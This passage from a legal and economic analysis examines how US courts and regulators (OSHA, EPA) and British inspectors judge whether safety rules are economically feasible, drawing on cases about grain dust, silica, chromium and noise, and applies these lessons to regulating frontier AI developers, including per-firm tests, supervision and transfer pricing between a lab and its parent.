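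The industry had not disputed how much harm OSHA was willing to accept. In the worst case, OSHA expected the rule to make 183 elevators unprofitable. Smith reports this as less than 1 percent of the elevators covered, but his own counts of about 13,200 country elevators and 450 inland terminals put it at about 1.3 percent. OSHA had also left out the roughly 16 percent of country elevators that were already losing money, reasoning that the rule would not be the cause of their failure. An AI regulator that counted this way would leave out every developer already running at a loss, including any that the cost of compliance would put out of business.

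OSHA then redid its estimate at the industry's rate of 1,500 square feet an hour. The estimated cost was much higher, but the agency still found the requirement feasible for the industry as a whole, and the court accepted this in April 1990. In *Enforcement Guidance*, Clark (1990) sent the court's order to OSHA's regional offices and told them to start issuing citations on August 1. The weak evidence had delayed enforcement by about 18 months but had not changed the finding, which suggests that the test allows fairly large errors in cost estimates when an industry's finances are sound. OSHA probably lost earlier because it had ignored the better evidence in its own files.

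On rehearing in the grain case, the Fifth Circuit also limited the strict version of the test. It accepted OSHA's view that the "to the extent feasible" clause covers hazards that harm people gradually, such as carcinogens and noise, but not sudden ones such as explosions. For sudden hazards, OSHA still has to show that an industry can afford the standard, since an unaffordable one could not be "reasonably necessary or appropriate", as the act requires of every standard. OSHA doesn't have to make the standard as strict as is feasible, but in the Fifth Circuit it must also show that the costs are reasonably related to the benefits. By that logic, many of the catastrophes people fear from AI would count as sudden hazards, and a regulator would have to show both.

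### The elements of the test

When a company or union challenges a new standard for a toxic material, OSHA has the burden of supporting its finding of economic feasibility with substantial evidence. Taken together, these decisions require the agency to:

1. assess each affected industry separately, and give reasons if it sets one deadline for industries that differ in what they can do;
2. make a reasonable estimate of the range of compliance costs from the best available evidence, and explain any correction it makes to other people's figures;
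3. compare those costs with the industry's profits and financial health, taking into account how far companies can raise prices;
4. show a reasonable likelihood that the industry will survive;
5. show a reasonable likelihood that its competitive structure will survive too, including its ability to compete with imports and substitutes.

OSHA must separately prove that the standard is technologically feasible, but it does not have to show that every company will survive or that the benefits exceed the costs. Once a court has upheld the standard, any employer who claims that it has turned out to be infeasible must prove it.

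### How many closures are too many?

None of these decisions gives a number. McGowan said only that the problem becomes more pressing as it spreads, and Wright allowed disaster for "some" marginal firms. The grain case comes closest to a figure, but it is weak authority for one. The industry did not argue that 183 elevators were too many, so the court never had to decide, and an elevator that runs at a loss for a year has not necessarily closed. Regulators have very little guidance for cases that fall between about 1 percent of companies and the collapse of an industry.

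The courts also have not said whether to measure an industry's losses by the number of companies or by market share. In an industry of 200 companies, the two largest might make half the goods and the 20 smallest 1 percent. Closing the 20 smallest would eliminate ten times as many companies as closing the two largest, but customers would hardly notice. Wright's reference to competitive structure suggests that market share should matter more than the number of companies, but he did not say how much of the market could be lost before a rule became infeasible.

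It is also unclear how finely to divide an industry. In a 1988 decision on a later asbestos standard, summarized in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Building & Constr. Trades Dep't, AFL-CIO v. Brock*, the D.C. Circuit told OSHA to consider different limits within an industry where feasibility varied. Brake repair shops employed 93 percent of the workers exposed to asbestos in what OSHA calls general industry, and their average exposure was already well below the new limit. Unions had asked for the finer division because those shops could meet a stricter standard than the rest, but a company could use the same argument to seek a looser one. If regulators kept subdividing by what each group could afford, they would eventually be setting limits for single companies, even though the courts had refused to guarantee any one company's survival.

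Wright did allow a single employer to defeat a standard by proving that its own failure would wreck competition in the industry. One cotton mill among hundreds could hardly have proved that, but one of three carmakers might have. Wright did not say how large the company would have to be.

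## How does a regulator calculate whether a requirement is feasible?

The courts never said how many closures are too many, so OSHA uses two rules of thumb. It generally considers a standard economically feasible if the estimated annual cost to an industry is less than 1 percent of the industry's revenue or 10 percent of its profit. A higher cost is a reason to study the industry more closely.

OSHA applied these figures in its 2016 standard for silica, a mineral in sand and stone whose dust can cause lung cancer and a lung disease called silicosis. The new limit was 50 micrograms per cubic meter of air, half the previous one for most industries. Employers disputed many of the estimates behind it, and the D.C. Circuit (2017) considered their complaints and upheld the standard. The employers did not challenge OSHA's overall method, so the court did not have to decide whether 1 percent and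 10 percent are the right figures.

### Estimating the cost

OSHA starts by sorting the affected companies into industries. Within each industry it identifies the jobs that expose workers to the hazard, collects data on how much of it they breathe in now, and looks for equipment or working methods that would bring exposure below the new limit. For silica, it concluded that employers could meet the limit in 87 of 90 job categories outside construction and in 19 of 23 construction tasks.

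The regulator then prices the cheapest combination of measures that would bring a typical company into compliance. Foundries complained that OSHA had described some controls as technologically feasible and then left them out of its cost estimate. The court accepted this because the standard doesn't specify which controls foundries must install, and OSHA can say that a control works without requiring anyone to buy it. But a foundry with an awkward building or an unusual process could pay much more than a typical one.

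OSHA could estimate costs more easily for construction because it had published a table of approved controls for common tasks. An employer who uses the controls in the table does not also have to prove that the air meets the limit. Many of these controls are inexpensive systems built into hand tools, and OSHA estimated that compliance would cost some kinds of builder less than $1,000 a year per affected workplace. Employers called such figures unrealistic, and OSHA replied that many firms have only a few affected workers. A regulator that specifies the measures can look up their cost instead of guessing how companies will achieve a required result.

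OSHA estimated costs by counting exposed workers, while a study that the employers relied on counted facilities. Suppose a ventilation system costs $100,000 and usually protects ten people. Counting by worker gives $10,000 each, so a foundry with two exposed workers would appear to need $20,000, although it might have to buy the whole system. Counting by facility can overestimate costs by including a full set of equipment for a foundry that already has some controls or has few workers to protect. The court accepted that both methods were imperfect and left the choice to OSHA.

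The most important choice may be which costs to attribute to the new rule. Workers exposed above the old limit of 100 micrograms were breathing about 300 on average, so their employers were already breaking the law. OSHA assumed that half the cost of getting such a workplace down to the new limit of 50 was the cost of obeying the old limit, and counted only the other half. It reasoned that companies needed the expensive equipment, mainly ventilation, to get from 300 to 100.

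*Occupational Exposure to Respirable Crystalline Silica*, a critique of OSHA's proposed rule from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, argues that OSHA greatly underestimated costs by assuming that every company already met the old limit. If a foundry must spend $200,000 a year to cut its silica level from 300 to 50 micrograms per cubic meter, and half of that goes toward reaching the old limit, OSHA counts only the other $100,000. The foundry still has to pay the full amount. OSHA's approach is fair, since a company should not get a looser standard because it ignored the last one, but it is too optimistic as a forecast of which companies will close.

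### Turning a purchase into a yearly cost

Companies buy most equipment once but earn revenue and profit every year. To compare them, an analyst converts the purchase price into equal yearly payments, using the same formula as for a loan:

A = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here C is the purchase price, r is the yearly interest rate, n is the number of years the equipment lasts, and A is the yearly payment. For a ventilation system that costs $1 million and lasts ten years, at 7 percent interest, A is about $142,000. If power, filters and maintenance cost another $60,000 a year, the total annualized cost is about $202,000. At 3 percent interest the total would be about $177,000, so the choice of rate has a moderate effect in this case.

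An annualized cost doesn't show that the company needs the million dollars at the start. A foundry with good credit can borrow it, but one that can't get a loan may be unable to comply even if the yearly cost looks small. Regulators can study separately whether companies can raise the money. In the 1970s, EPA commissioned a study of whether the steel industry could finance water-pollution controls. Driesen cites a 1977 decision in which an appeals court sent the matter back because EPA had not adequately considered that study.

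### The two screening ratios

If the foundry in this example has revenue of $25 million and a profit of $1.5 million, the annualized cost is 0.8 percent of its revenue and 13.5 percent of its profit. An industry of such foundries would be under OSHA's revenue screen but over its profit screen.

The revenue ratio is roughly how much the foundry would have to raise its prices to recover the whole cost, assuming it sold as much as before. The profit ratio is how much of its profit it would lose if it could not raise prices at all. A company with a 10 percent profit margin reaches both screens at the same cost. A company with a lower margin reaches the profit screen first, and one with a higher margin reaches the revenue screen first. At a 30 percent margin, for example, a cost of 1 percent of revenue takes only about 3 percent of profit. The profit ratio has no useful meaning for an industry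 that is losing money, which is a problem in applying it to young AI companies.

Three industries challenged the silica standard on economic grounds, and all three fell below both screens. They were construction, foundries and fracking (pumping water and sand into rock to release oil and gas). The table uses the profit ratios from the court's decision, which for construction and foundries are those of the worst-affected subgroup. The last two columns show how much costs would have had to rise, or profits fall, for the ratio to reach 10 percent.

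| Industry | Cost as a share of profit | Rise in cost needed | Or fall in profit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 3.66% | 173% | 63% |
| Foundries | 5.62% | 78% | 44% |
| Fracking | 7.94% | 26% | 21% |

The court relied on these margins. For example, OSHA had assumed without explanation that builders use their equipment 150 days a year. The court called any error harmless, since construction costs would have to triple to exceed the screening threshold. The employers had also misunderstood the assumption, thinking that a short working year made costs look too low. OSHA was dividing a yearly equipment cost by the number of days, so a shorter year made the daily cost higher. A tool that costs $1,500 a year costs $10 a day over 150 days and $6 a day over 250.

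Fracking had much less room for error, since a 21 percent fall in profit would have put it over OSHA's screening threshold. Oil prices had dropped, oil companies were going bankrupt, and the industry argued that OSHA's revenue and profit figures were out of date. OSHA cited a forecast that oil prices would recover, and pointed out that the standard would cost the industry a small fraction of what it gained or lost from ordinary swings in energy prices. It also gave fracking companies five years to comply. The court found this sufficient. The comparison with energy prices is reassuring about the industry as a whole, but less so about companies already weakened by the price drop, which even a small extra cost might put out of business.

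### What happens above a screen

Costs above OSHA's screening thresholds do not by themselves prove that a rule is infeasible. Costs for small fracking companies and the smallest foundries exceeded those thresholds, and employers argued that this alone should defeat the standard. The court disagreed because OSHA had analyzed these companies further and reasonably concluded that the industries would not suffer massive dislocation, and because the legal test allows for the failure of some marginal firms.

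OSHA uses a stricter screen to decide whether a rule will significantly affect small businesses, with thresholds of 1 percent of revenue and 5 percent of profit. The American Action Forum's *Regulation Review* found that small companies exceeded the revenue threshold in one industry and the profit threshold in 15. The silica rule affected more than 650,000 organizations, about 99 percent of them small businesses or government bodies. OSHA could not certify that the effect on them would be insignificant, so it had to publish a separate analysis of that effect, but it did not have to relax the limit.

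To predict closures, a regulator needs to know how profits vary between companies and how much of the cost of complying they can pass on to customers. In a hypothetical industry of 100 foundries, for example, sixty earn $1.5 million a year each, thirty earn $300,000, and ten earn $150,000. All need the same equipment to comply. The regulator is considering three limits, and a foundry closes if complying would make it lose money.

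| Yearly cost per foundry | Share of industry profit | Closures if prices can't rise | Closures if higher prices recover half the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90,000 | 9% | 0 | 0 |
| $200,000 | 20% | 10 | 0 |
| $500,000 | 50% | 40 | 10 |

The middle limit costs twice as much as the profit screen allows, yet it would close at most ten foundries and possibly none. The strictest limit might close 40 or only ten, depending entirely on how much customers will pay. In an industry that competes with imports, the number would probably be closer to 40.

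The regulator still has to decide whether losing ten foundries is acceptable. Those ten are a tenth of the companies but earn only 1.5 percent of the profit, and the courts have not said which of the two shares matters. Real closures are also harder to predict than in this example. An owner who has already paid for the equipment may run at a loss for a year or two, hoping business improves, while another may close a profitable foundry because the land is worth more as housing.

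### Why OSHA stopped at 5 micrograms of chromium

Many industries use hexavalent chromium for purposes such as preventing corrosion, but it causes lung cancer when workers breathe it in. OSHA's limit for workplace air had been 52 micrograms per cubic meter since 1971. In 2004, OSHA proposed lowering it to 1. Many companies said that this was infeasible, while the advocacy group Public Citizen and some unions said that even 1 was too high. In 2006, OSHA settled on 5, and both sides went to court.

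The Department of Labor's *Public Citizen Health Research Group Brief* (2007), which defended the rule, gives OSHA's estimates of the risk from breathing chromium over a 45-year working life at the old and new limits. In the table below, the figure for a limit of 1 is a rough calculation based on OSHA's finding that risk rises in proportion to exposure.

| Limit (micrograms) | Extra lung cancers per 1,000 workers | Outcome |
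|---|---|---|
| 52 | 101 to 351 | In force from 1971 |
| 5 | 10 to 45 | Adopted in 2006 |
| 1 | About 2 to 9 | Proposed in 2004, then dropped |

OSHA expected the limit of 5 to prevent between 1,782 and 6,546 cancers over the working lives of the people then exposed, or 40 to 145 deaths a year. The rule affected about 558,000 workers at 52,000 workplaces.

A stricter limit would have done more good. Even the low estimate at 5 micrograms, ten cancers per 1,000 workers, is ten times the risk that the Supreme Court has used as a benchmark for significance. The 1970 act requires OSHA to go as far as feasibility allows, and the agency stopped at 5 micrograms because it could not show that a lower limit was feasible for a majority of the affected workers.

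Most of the difficulty was technological, as the Harvard Law Review note found. In the preamble to the rule, OSHA (2006) said it judged technological feasibility by workers' median exposure. In court, it added that reliance on respirators was too widespread if almost a third or more of the exposed workers in a group would need them.

Some employers could have met a limit below 5 micrograms. OSHA considered setting stricter limits for them but decided that several limits would be harder to write, follow and enforce. Instead, it gave them an incentive to reduce exposure further, since an employer who keeps exposure below 2.5 micrograms avoids the continuing cost of air monitoring and medical checks. The rule's summary in the Federal Register also mentions a compliance alternative for a small sector that could not meet the limit of 5.

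The Mercatus Center reviewers noted that OSHA did not estimate the cost of a 25-microgram limit for silica because it had judged that limit technologically out of reach in most operations. A regulator that assesses technology first learns whether an industry can afford the options that engineers think possible, but not whether it could afford stricter ones. If the technology improved a few years later, the regulator would have to redo the financial analysis.

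### Who counts as the industry

OSHA chose a single chromium limit, so what most workers' employers could do determined how well the remaining workers were protected. The way a regulator groups companies can change the financial result just as much. In the made-up foundry industry, the cheapest limit costs 9 percent of total profit, which is under the 10 percent screen. Suppose the ten smallest foundries all make church bells, and the regulator treats bell making as a separate industry. The limit would then cost 60 percent of that industry's profit, even though no foundry's finances had changed. The sixty largest foundries, taken separately, would pay only 6 percent of their profit.

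OSHA assessed fracking as part of the wider category "Support Activities for Oil and Gas Operations". If that category included profitable companies that hardly use sand, their earnings would have made the standard look more affordable than it was for the companies that had to comply. But a broad category can be more accurate when the same companies do several kinds of work and can use the profits from one to pay for another.

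The silica decision also shows that a feasibility finding can depend on whether a group counts as an industry or as part of one. The smallest foundries exceeded the screening threshold, but the court treated them as marginal members of a larger industry. If they had made a distinct product and OSHA had classified them separately, the same numbers would have put a whole industry over the threshold. OSHA might still have found the standard feasible for them, but it could not have relied on the financial health of the larger foundries.

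Masur and Posner's complaint about industry definitions is part of a wider criticism of feasibility analysis. *Against Feasibility Analysis* (2010) examines one OSHA rule and one EPA rule and concludes that the method produces both too much regulation and too little. Driesen agrees that agencies' practice has not been entirely satisfactory, but argues that the technical problems Masur and Posner found also affect cost-benefit analysis. He is only partly right about grouping. If every company faces the same limit, the limit's total cost and total benefit are the same however the regulator groups the companies. Grouping affects a cost-benefit analysis mainly when each group can have its own limit, but it can change a screening ratio even when the limit is uniform.

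### How far off can the estimates be?

Forecasts of the cost of the silica rule differed about tenfold. Business Insurance (2016) reported that the Construction Industry Safety Coalition, a group of employers' associations, expected it to cost builders $5 billion a year, against OSHA's estimate of $511 million. OSHA's figure came from its original proposal, which put the total for all industries at $657.9 million a year in 2009 dollars. The Congressional Research Service's *Respirable Crystalline Silica in the Workplace* reports that the agency's total had grown to just over $1 billion by the final rule. Inflation probably explains some but not most of the increase.

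If OSHA's final estimate for construction had been too low by a factor of ten, roughly the gap between the coalition's figure and the original one, the cost to the worst-affected builders would have been about 37 percent of their profit instead of 3.66 percent. That wouldn't prove the standard infeasible, but OSHA would have needed a much better argument than the screen. The coalition had an obvious reason to estimate high, and OSHA had a reason to estimate low because it was defending its rule. The court did not try to decide whose estimate was closer, since OSHA's only had to rest on substantial evidence.

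A cost estimate based on equipment for sale today can make a rule look too expensive, because the equipment may get cheaper or better before companies have to install it. OSHA gave fracking companies five years to install controls partly because the controls were still being developed, and the inventor of one device told the agency that it had taken only three years to develop.

Other errors make a rule look too cheap, including the use of outdated revenue and profit figures. *Alternatives to OSHA Draft Proposed Hexavalent Chromium Standards*, a critical report on an early draft of the chromium rule, criticized OSHA for using revenues from the 1997 economic census and a base year of 2000, although American manufacturing had declined sharply since then. If the foundry with the $202,000 cost saw its profit fall from $1.5 million to $1 million, its ratio of cost to profit would rise from 13.5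 to 20 percent even if ventilation cost the same. In a fast-changing industry, old profit figures could distort the calculation more than a poor estimate of compliance costs.

Regulators also depend on companies for much of their information. When electric utilities asked OSHA to exempt coal ash from its chromium rule, their trade association, which had 245 member companies, gave the agency only nine ash samples, according to the Department of Labor. The samples varied so much that OSHA refused a blanket exemption, though it expected most utilities to be exempt because their workers inhaled so little chromium. The department was arguing against the utilities in court and had reason to stress how little they had supplied. Even so, a company that wants to show a rule is unaffordable has an incentive to be selective about the data it provides.

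Both sides in these disputes relied on forecasts, so the disputes cannot settle which side was right. To find out, someone would have to check after the deadline what companies had spent and subtract what they would have spent without the rule. It would be just as hard to tell whether a rule had caused closures, because oil companies were already going bankrupt before the silica rule took effect. Before a rule takes effect, a regulator can at least calculate how large an error would have to be to change its conclusion about feasibility, as with the silica margins.

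## Should each company get its own test?

American regulators generally set a safety requirement for a whole industry and consider a single company's finances later, if at all, when it applies for a permit or contests a citation. British inspectors don't consider a company's finances at any stage. There are so few frontier AI developers that a regulator could study each one, but tailoring duties to each developer's finances would give developers a reason to look poor.

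### Arguments for an industry-wide test

An industry-wide test is cheaper because the regulator studies an industry once instead of studying every company in it. In 1977, EPA issued water-pollution limits that affected about 4,800 crushed-stone plants and 6,000 coal facilities, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Environmental Protection Agency v. National Crushed Stone Association* (1980). Senators had wanted to spare the agency from working out the economic effect on "any individual plant in a single community". The cost argument is much weaker for an industry of five companies.

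A per-firm test also needs more private information, such as a company's debts, contracts and spending plans, and most of it comes from the company itself. An industry-wide test can use totals that one company's bookkeeping hardly affects. This advantage is smaller in AI, because one developer may make up most of the total for five.

Judge McGowan worried that employers could escape a rule by neglecting safety, and that worry applies even when there are only a few companies. Suppose two foundries earn the same profits for ten years. One installs ventilation, and the other borrows heavily and pays the money out to its owners. If a regulator then requires ventilation, only the second foundry can say it can't afford to comply, and a simple per-firm test would excuse it. The regulator could refuse relief to companies that caused their own difficulties, but it would then have to find out why each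 one was short of money.

A per-firm test can also give the weakest company an advantage over its rivals. Ten quarries, for example, might each have to spend $100,000 a year on treating waste water. Nine earn $2 million a year each, and the tenth earns $50,000. If the regulator excuses the tenth, that quarry can charge less than the others, and the people downstream get dirtier water because of its finances. A quarry that small is unlikely to take much business from its competitors, but a developer that is losing money could have millions of users and be one of the strongest competitors in its market.

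### Arguments for a per-firm test

The rule would cost the ten quarries a total of $1 million a year, or about 5.5 percent of their combined profit. That is well under OSHA's 10 percent screen, but the tenth quarry would pay twice its annual profit. An industry average can therefore hide costs that would ruin one company. Courts have knowingly accepted such losses since the 1970s, so the objection is more to their willingness to let some companies fail than to their arithmetic.

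A narrow exemption can also protect a strict general rule. A single limit that all ten quarries could survive would have to cost less than $50,000 a year, and nine quarries would then pollute more than they needed to. If the regulator excused the tenth, it could keep the strict limit for the others. This only helps if the regulator would otherwise relax the limit for everyone rather than let the tenth quarry close. Regulators are probably less willing to let a large or famous company fail, so the argument deserves more weight in AI than in quarrying.

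Compliance also costs some companies more than others. A quarry on a steep site might pay three times as much as its neighbor for the same treatment pond. That difference is a good reason to treat the quarry separately, but the regulator can do so without looking at the owner's finances. The distinction between a company's compliance costs and its finances was central to the dispute over EPA's limits.

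### The two stages of water-pollution limits

The Clean Water Act required existing plants to clean up in two steps. By 1977, they had to meet limits based on the "best practicable" technology. EPA derived these from the average performance of the best plants in each industry, after comparing the cost with the pollution removed. By 1987 at the latest, plants had to meet limits based on the best technology "economically achievable" for their industry. EPA still had to consider cost when setting these limits, but no longer had to compare it with the benefits.

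EPA offered a variance from the first set of limits to any plant that was "fundamentally different" from those it had studied, for example in its equipment or manufacturing process. A plant could qualify by showing that compliance would cost it several times as much as EPA had assumed, but not by showing that it couldn't afford to comply. A variance could also make the limit stricter if the plant's circumstances justified it.

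Quarry and coal companies argued that EPA had to consider what each operator could afford, and a federal appeals court agreed. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. Justice White reasoned that a fundamentally different plant reveals a gap in EPA's calculations, while an owner's inability to pay ordinary compliance costs shows only that "the costs happened to fall on one particular operator" who is worse off than another. If EPA excused that owner, it would be permitting the practices it had rejected when it set the limit.

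White also thought Congress had knowingly accepted that some plants would close. It passed the law despite a government study predicting that the first set of limits would close 200 to 300 plants. Senator Nelson had warned that economic variances often became "a tool used by powerful political interests". Congress instead authorized cheap loans for small businesses and let EPA investigate any company's claim that the limits would force it to close. EPA publishes its findings but cannot use this procedure to relax a limit. One representative who favored these inquiries suspected that companies were blaming pollution rules for changes they would have made anyway. An AI regulator could use the same power when a developer threatened to abandon frontier work over a safety rule.

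Congress did allow for an operator's finances at the second stage. Under section 301(c) of the act, EPA may relax a second-stage limit if the applicant shows that the modified limit represents the most technology that "the owner or operator" can afford and will still bring "reasonable further progress" toward ending pollution. An owner who can afford the full system does not qualify. If the full system costs $100,000 a year and the owner can afford only $60,000, the owner has to buy the best technology that $60,000 a year will pay for.

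White thought the difference between the stages made sense because the second set of limits already required as much as an industry could afford, and section 301(c) applied the same requirement to a single plant. The first set was a minimum, and letting poor companies fall below it would have defeated its purpose. A legislature could regulate frontier AI the same way, with a minimum for every developer and further duties that depend on each developer's means. The state AI laws instead lower the minimum for developers whose revenue is below a threshold.

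### When an employer contests a citation

Under some OSHA standards, feasibility is at issue again each time the agency cites an employer. The noise standard, for example, requires employers to use "feasible" engineering or administrative controls, such as quieter machines or shorter shifts in noisy areas, before relying on earplugs. In the *Sun Ship* case, OSHA cited a Pennsylvania shipyard where a blacksmith ground steel rings at about 102 decibels. An expert recommended a muffler for the grinder and a wooden workbench with clamps, which together would cost about $2,500.

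OSHRC decided in 1982 that controls are generally infeasible if their cost would seriously jeopardize the cited employer's long-term profitability and competitiveness. It kept McGowan's exception for an employer that had lagged behind its industry. The Secretary of Labor, who brings these cases, had to prove either that the employer could afford the controls or that the exception applied. The shipyard had annual sales of more than $100 million, so OSHRC readily inferred that it could afford $2,500.

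One commissioner, Cleary, suggested that the Secretary could make a first showing by comparing the cost of the controls with the company's usual investments, cash flow or profits, using public reports or documents obtained in the case. The employer could answer that the figures were wrong or left out indirect costs, such as lost production. It could also show that it could afford the controls at the cited machine but not throughout the plant. Without that last defense, the Secretary could show that the controls were affordable for each machine without considering the cost of the whole program. An AI regulator could make a similar mistake by judging the cost of tests, audits and security separately when a developer has to pay for all of them at once.

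OSHRC also said it would consider giving an employer more time before declaring controls infeasible. Chairman Rowland dissented. He thought every noise citation would become a "mini-rulemaking", without the evidence that regulators collect in a real rulemaking, and that employers would be treated unequally as a result. The majority replied that most noise controls were cheap enough that the question would not arise.

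The test lasted less than two years. In *The Sherwin-Williams Company* in 1984, Commissioner Buckley went back to weighing the benefits of noise controls against their cost. He relied on an opinion in which Judge Hug, of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, had held that the noise rules permit such weighing. The case concerned a can factory in Chicago where controls for 250 to 280 workers would have cost $1.2 million, plus $200,000 a year, while earplugs and other protective equipment cost about $4,000 a year. Under Buckley's approach, the employer produces evidence of cost, and the Secretary then has to show that the benefit of the controls justifies their extra cost over the alternatives. The Secretary lost, and the decision did not depend on whether Sherwin-Williams could have afforded the controls.

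OSHA (2010) proposed returning to something close to the *Sun Ship* test. The proposal would have treated noise controls as feasible unless their cost threatened the employer's ability to stay in business, with the same exception for employers that had fallen behind their industry. The agency said it rarely cited employers for failing to install these controls, because earplugs and hearing tests almost always cost less.

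### Which year's profit?

A later case about silica dust, OSHRC's *Smith Steel Casting Company*, shows how hard it can be to judge one company's finances. An engineer had designed a new sand-handling system for the foundry, which would cost $281,300 to install. Spread over 20 years and with running costs added, that came to $74,100 a year. The system would also save $66,300 a year in wages, so the net cost was $7,800 a year.

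At first the Secretary's only evidence of Smith Steel's finances was its revenue and profit for 1979. A federal appeals court found this insufficient, because the company might have lost money in the three years before or after, and sent the case back for more evidence. Smith Steel then supplied figures for 1976 to 1985. The table compares the full cost of $74,100, ignoring the savings on wages, with the company's pre-tax profit in six of those years.

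| Year | Profit or loss | Cost as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | $70,710 | 105% |
| 1979 | $480,317 | 15% |
| 1981 | $1,072,935 | 7% |
| 1982 | $87,972 | 84% |
| 1983 | Loss of $632,581 | None |
| 1985 | $269,352 | 28% |

OSHRC considered all ten years of Smith Steel's profits and found that the company could pay for the system. A regulator who looked at only one year would have found the system easily affordable in 1981 but not in 1983. OSHRC put the company's average profit at about $250,000 a year, but its own figures average about $200,000. It seems to have divided the ten-year total by eight. The mistake probably did not affect the result, since even the full cost was only 37 percent of the correct average.

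OSHRC's ruling on the burden of proof mattered more. It said that the Secretary did not have to prove the cost of the controls with certainty. A reasonable case was enough because Smith Steel offered no evidence against the engineer's estimate. If a regulator had to prove every detail of a company's finances, the company could win by saying little. But OSHRC decided only the question the appeals court had sent it, and expressly left open the general test of feasibility.

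The appeals court was also willing to protect Smith Steel from bankruptcy because the company could give its workers respirators if it couldn't afford the new system. Earplugs were the alternative in the noise cases. A per-firm exemption does less harm when the company has to use a cheaper safeguard that works nearly as well.

A frontier developer may not have a cheaper safeguard of that kind. If it can't afford to protect its model weights, a written policy won't stop someone from stealing them. It might have to train a less capable model, or none at all, until it can pay for better security. An AI regulator considering an exemption should therefore ask what would control the risk in the meantime. If nothing would, the developer's inability to pay is a weak reason to grant the exemption.

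### The British rule

HSE tells its inspectors to disregard both a company's own finances and the financial viability of a particular project. Under this rule, a developer could not defend weak safeguards by saying that stronger ones would make its new model unprofitable.

British inspectors do consider differences in the cost of the work. According to HSE, fitting a safeguard to an existing plant may cost more than designing it into a new one, and the old plant may have fewer years left to benefit from it. The old plant may then lawfully remain more dangerous than the new one. White made much the same distinction in the water-pollution case, where a plant's unusual circumstances could count, but not its owner's lack of money.

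According to a summary by WorkNest, a consultancy, the Court of Appeal confirmed in 1999 that small employers can't use a lack of money to get a lower safety standard. WorkNest adds that resources are sometimes considered, because a small employer may never be able to afford the most advanced controls that a large organization uses. Considering resources seems to conflict with HSE's rule, but differences in the amount of risk could explain much of the gap between small and large employers. A machine that protects 500 workers in a large factory might protect only five in a small one, so the small employer could refuse it as poor value without citing its finances. The same reasoning wouldn't help a small AI developer whose model was as dangerous as a large rival's.

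### Supervising each AI developer

Wills makes the best-developed proposal for treating frontier developers individually in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, published by the research organization GovAI. He recommends that governments supervise these companies, as they already do banks. Supervisors have wide access to a company's internal information and discretion over how to respond to what they learn. The law might, for instance, forbid companies from using more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model unless they accept supervision.

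Supervisors would begin by receiving regular reports on each developer's activities, safety measures and test results. They could ask for more information, read internal documents and observe meetings. At first they might only share one developer's good practices with the others. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, order changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's license.

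Wills wants supervisors to respond to risk and does not propose lighter duties for developers that are short of money. But with the same access, supervisors would have most of what they would need for a per-firm test. A supervisor who knew a developer's budget could judge whether the developer could pay for a security program this year or would have to wait until next year. Supervisors could also vary the method without lowering the standard. For example, they could let one developer guard its own data center and another rely on a cloud company, as long as the model weights were equally hard to steal.

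In a longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should supervise companies only when no other kind of regulation can achieve the objective, and when the objective is important enough to justify the risks of giving officials discretion. He believes frontier AI meets both conditions. The argument is more persuasive for safety than for affordability. Officials may need discretion over safety because nobody can write rules for dangers that nobody yet understands. A company's ability to pay is a more familiar problem, and a legislature could specify in advance which accounts, years and costs to consider.

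Wills acknowledges serious drawbacks to supervision. Supervisors may become too deferential to the companies they oversee, particularly when those companies can offer them much higher salaries. They may make arbitrary decisions or leave companies unsure how to comply, and the confidential information they hold could attract hackers. A per-firm test would worsen the problems of deference and arbitrary decisions. If a supervisor excused a developer from a $100 million security program on the basis of confidential accounts, competitors could not check whether the developer had needed the help. The regulator could publish each variance with its reasons and an expiry date, but it would probably have to withhold some of the most important figures.

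### A developer with a wealthy parent

A developer that belongs to a larger group can change its apparent ability to pay without changing what the group can afford. Suppose an AI lab takes in $900 million a year from customers. It spends $250 million on staff and other costs and buys computing from its parent company for $500 million, roughly the market price, leaving a profit of $150 million. The parent earns another $20 billion from its other businesses and from selling computing to the lab. A proposed security rule would cost the lab $100 million a year.

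The parent can set whatever price it likes for the computing. The table shows the results of three prices, ignoring tax.

| Price of computing | Lab's profit before the rule | Lab's result after the rule | Group's profit after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $150 million | Profit of $50 million | $20.05 billion |
| $650 million | Zero | Loss of $100 million | $20.05 billion |
| $300 million | $350 million | Profit of $250 million | $20.05 billion |

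At $650 million, the lab can apply for a variance with accurate accounts showing that it has no profit to spend, even though the parent has only moved $150 million from one part of the group to another.

The parent might prefer the $300 million price if the regulator were using an industry-wide test. That price would make the lab look more profitable, which could help persuade the regulator that the industry could afford the rule. Independent rivals would then have to pay for the same security without a parent to subsidize them. One lab's accounts would barely affect the total in an industry of several hundred companies, but they might determine the test's result in an industry of five.

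A regulator could recalculate the lab's profit using the market price of computing. But few companies buy computing on this scale, and their contracts may include discounts or investments that make the real price hard to establish. Using the whole group's profit would be simpler, because payments between its members cancel out. The security rule would then cost about 0.5 percent of profit whatever price the parent charged.

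The wording of the law would determine whether the regulator could count a parent company's money. Section 301(c) refers to the means of "the owner or operator", which gives a regulator some basis for looking beyond the plant's own accounts. A parent might reply that it owns shares in the company and that the company owns the plant. The U.S. Supreme Court did not have to settle that point in the quarry case. The *Sun Ship* test refers to "the cited employer", which would give the parent a better argument for excluding its own money. A frontier AI law with a per-firm test should therefore specify whose finances count.

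Counting the group's money does not oblige the parent to spend it. The parent could refuse to help and let the lab fail or carry on with poor security. A regulator that relied on the parent's wealth would need a binding guarantee from the parent before the lab trained its next model.

The parent could also sell most of its shares in the lab and keep supplying its computing. The lab would no longer be a subsidiary, and its results would probably drop out of the group's combined accounts. But if the lab had nowhere else to buy enough computing, its former parent could still make it look rich or poor by changing the price. The regulator would therefore have to examine the supply contract as well as the accounts.

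## What happens to companies that cannot afford to comply?

Some of them close. Regulators can reduce the number of closures by allowing more time or setting a looser limit for small companies, and OSHA has done both. Closing a factory ends the hazard to its workers, but when a frontier AI developer closes, someone still holds its model weights, so its failure could leave the public in more danger than before.

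### Why a company is marginal

Judge McGowan's marginal employer could not afford to catch up because it had neglected safety. Other companies are marginal because they are small. If guarding model weights cost every developer $20 million a year, a developer with $2 billion in revenue would spend 1 percent of its revenue on this, and one with $100 million would spend 20 percent. Others are failing for unrelated reasons and would close with or without the rule.

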